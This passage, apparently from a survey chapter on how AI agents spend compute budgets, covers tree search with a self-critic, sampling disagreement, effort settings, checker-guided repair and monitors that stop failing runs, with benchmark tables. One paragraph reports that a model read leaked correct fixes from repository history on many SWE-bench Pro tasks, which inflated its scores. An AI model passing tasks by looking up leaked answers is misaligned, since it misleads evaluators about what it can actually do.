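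The model's check wasn't reliable enough to decide when to stop. BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed, compared with 24.6% when it continued, so some of the answers that passed must have been wrong.

An agent may also overrun a budget it can see. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a timer they could check and three quarters of the time they normally took. On competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer every time but finished only a third of the problems within the limit. Training with time limits helped. Qwen3-8B finished 30% of the problems on time, and a model of the same size trained this way finished 53%.

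### Narrowing a search as the budget shrinks

Some scaffolds control the spending themselves. The tree search that Li and colleagues developed first calculates r, the share of the budget that remains. It uses the share of tool calls or of output tokens, whichever is lower. The chance of expanding a node with value V is then proportional to

V^(1/r).

With the full budget left, nodes with values of 0.8 and 0.6 have 57% and 43% chances of being chosen. The better node's chance rises to 76% when a quarter of the budget is left, and to 95% when a tenth is left.

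The values come from the same model, acting as a critic. Because models tend to overrate their own work, the critic scores how much the latest step added instead of how good the whole attempt looks. The model continues from a step that helped and tries a different direction after one that added nothing. Once the value passes a threshold, the model writes an answer.

On four sets of questions that require several lookups, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b got 33.8% exactly right using a search method with a critic and a limit of five tool calls. Majority voting over separate attempts scored 19.4% with the same limit and 33.4% with 20 calls. The comparison favors the search method because the budget doesn't count input tokens, and the critic has to read every new node. The search method also forces an answer when the budget runs out, while the vote counts only completed attempts.

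Tests that removed parts of the method show that it depends heavily on the critic. With ten tool calls, voting scored 26.8%, and a tree search that chose nodes at random scored 21.5%. Using the critic's ratings raised the tree search's score to 30.9%, and adjusting for the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%. The ratings were therefore useful for comparing partial attempts, even though models are poor judges of whether finished work is right.

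### Spending more when samples disagree

A scaffold can sample the next action several times instead of asking for a rating. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, the model proposes five actions at each step, and the scaffold groups those that mean the same thing. If three proposals are to click "Submit", one is to scroll down and one is to go back, the margin between the top two choices is 40 percentage points (60% − 20%). The agent takes the most common action if the margin is large; otherwise, the scaffold makes another model call to choose among the candidates. A second version measures disagreement by entropy, which is higher when the votes are more spread out.

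The results with gpt-oss-120b on two sets of web tasks were:

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority of five | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Extra call at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Extra call if the margin is small | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |
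| Extra call if entropy is high | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

On WebArena-Lite, majority voting used about 10 million tokens for each success it added over a single sample. With the margin rule, each added success took 3.4 million. That is still about 14 times the average for a single sample, because the agent draws all five samples even at obvious steps. The rule can skip only the extra call, which it still makes at 40% to 60% of steps.

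Disagreement among the samples was a modestly useful signal for when to make the extra call. The call lowered success by 4.4 percentage points on tasks where the samples mostly agreed, and raised it by four to six points where they disagreed more. The success rate was 35.0% on tasks where the extra call overruled a strong majority at least once, compared with 46.9% on the rest. This gap may partly reflect difficulty, because long, difficult tasks offer more chances to overrule a majority.

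The table uses the best threshold for each version. The average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, still better than voting. But agreement only measures consistency, so five samples can agree on the same mistake.

### Choosing how hard to think

Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared these settings on eight models. The percentages of tasks solved by two of them, on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, were:

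| Effort | Luna, Terminal-Bench | Sol, Terminal-Bench | Sol, SWE-bench Pro | Sol, SWE-bench Pro without leaked fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 43.2 |
| Low | 49.4 | 76.4 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| Medium | 52.8 | 76.4 | 72.7 | 56.8 |
| High | 62.9 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 61.4 |
| Extra high | 70.8 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 59.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model, improved at every level. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from low to medium on Terminal-Bench, then gained nine points at high. From high to extra high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. In a separate test with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

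The last two columns differ because the original SWE-bench Pro files included each project's later history, which contained the correct fix. Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, extra high did no better than low. With only 44 tasks, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed, but much of the apparent gain from thinking harder came from looking up the answer.

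Higher effort also costs more on tasks that don't need it. On the original SWE-bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost was $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at extra high. At extra high, the agent reasoned more at each step and made nearly twice as many model calls, so it also reread more text. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost, because the agent may make more calls. On tasks that Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning.

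Choosing an effort level in advance requires knowing how hard a task is. Models that chose from the task description did no better overall than random assignment. Agents were similarly poor at forecasting their own token use. A failed test was a better signal. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and retried at the highest only after a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with always using extra high, and cost 17% less. Counting the user's waiting time at the average US wage increased the saving to 26%.

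Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt. The team therefore compared different pairs of attempts on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, running the second attempt only if the first failed. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra high | Extra high both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
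| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

If a solved task is worth $15, the best choice depends on the model. With Sol, retrying at extra high instead of low is worthwhile at about $12 per additional solved task, but starting at extra high as well costs too much, at about $73. With Luna, starting at extra high costs less than a dollar per additional solved task. With Sonnet 5, even the first increase costs $47 per additional solved task.

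The choice of model mattered more than the effort level. Luna at extra-high effort solved more tasks than Sonnet 5 did with any pair of settings, at a small fraction of the cost. Moving from Luna at extra-high effort to Sol's low-then-extra-high policy would cost about $54 for each additional task solved. All these figures assume the agent has a reliable test for when to retry.

### Repairing what a checker flags

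One form of retry uses fewer tokens by correcting only what a checker finds wrong. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about financial reports. Before each model call, the scaffold counts the prompt's tokens and reserves enough for the longest allowed reply. If the total would exceed the remaining budget, it does not make the call. After the reply, it returns the unused tokens to the budget. Each input token counts as about a sixth of an output token, in line with its price.

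The agent first plans its searches, then retrieves passages and writes an answer. An ordinary program checks that the sources exist, the arithmetic is right, and the units and periods match, without seeing the correct answer. If the answer fails, the agent can write another or repair it using the program's findings, as far as the budget allows. The comparison was a single model call without planning or checking:

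| Budget in output-token equivalents | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, the plan left too few for an answer. Looking one step ahead fails here because a plan is useless unless the agent has enough tokens left for the steps that follow it.

The results provide little evidence about the effect of repair itself. The advantage appeared at 1,500 tokens, which was enough for only one answer and no repairs. It stayed between three and five percentage points as the repair allowance grew, so planning the searches may explain most of it.

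The checker also caught few of the mistakes. With budgets of 8,000 tokens or more, the agent made repairs on only 12% to 19% of questions and wrote 1.4 answers on average, yet more than half of its final answers were wrong. Most of the wrong answers had apparently passed the check. A program can confirm that a sum is correct without detecting that the figures in it are the wrong ones.

### Abandoning a run

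The oldest stopping rules don't require an estimate of whether the agent will succeed. A step limit ends a run after a fixed number of steps. Loop detection, used in Reflexion's household tests, stops an agent that keeps repeating itself. It can also stop an agent that has good reason to keep checking whether a slow job has finished, and it misses one that is stuck in a loop but varies its commands.

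A more flexible rule is to ask the agent whether it can still finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, SWE-bench tasks and a warehouse simulation. For every turn, they then showed the model its own record up to that point and asked it to estimate how much more budget it needed or declare the task impossible.

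Stopping each run the first time the model judged the task "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most, but it also wrongly gave up at 6.6% of the turns it judged in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 saved the least and wrongly gave up at 2.2% of those turns. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for the judgment, which requires the model to read the record at every turn.

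Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose that without the rule, 60 of 100 runs would succeed and all would use the same number of tokens. The rule halves the tokens used in the 40 failures but also stops three runs that would have succeeded. Tokens per correct answer fall by about 16%, but the total saving is only 20 runs' worth of tokens, or about seven runs for each lost success. A success was worth 30 trials in the example at the start of this section, so abandoning runs this way would lose money.

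The models were also late to detect failure. In failed runs, they still classed the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on the puzzles raised its accuracy at predicting success from 25.5% to about 90%. But when Lin and colleagues tested trained models on another kind of task, the models' overall scores for budget estimates dropped by about two thirds or more.

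A developer can train a separate monitor on past runs to decide when to stop, instead of asking the agent. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) was trained on SWE-bench runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The developer sets the share of successful runs it may wrongly stop, and the monitor stops as many failing runs as it can within that limit. The scaffold then passes useful partial progress from the stopped run to a new attempt. With 5% of successful runs wrongly stopped, the method used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens. *StopLoss* (2026) trains a monitor that uses less compute and reads only short stretches of actions and results, so it also works with models whose internals are private.

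A monitor that predicts whether a run will fail can appear accurate just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes to test for this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. After stopping a run, restarting makes sense if only that run has gone wrong. If the task is too hard for the model, it makes more sense to give up or pass the task to a stronger one.

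Early in a run, the monitor may have little evidence of either kind. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tests predictions mainly after 20,000 tokens of a coding agent's record. In its main set of runs, 88% of those still active at that point had run a test, but only 33% had made a detectable edit. For most runs, the monitor would have to predict whether a fix will work before the agent has started writing it.

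Agents can also keep working after they have succeeded. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures when a coding agent's fix first becomes correct, and the steps after that point are the most that stopping on success could avoid. Those steps waste tokens, and their edits sometimes break the correct fix. A scaffold with a reliable test can save a copy of the code and stop as soon as the test passes. Without such a test, it has to rely on the agent to judge when the work is finished.
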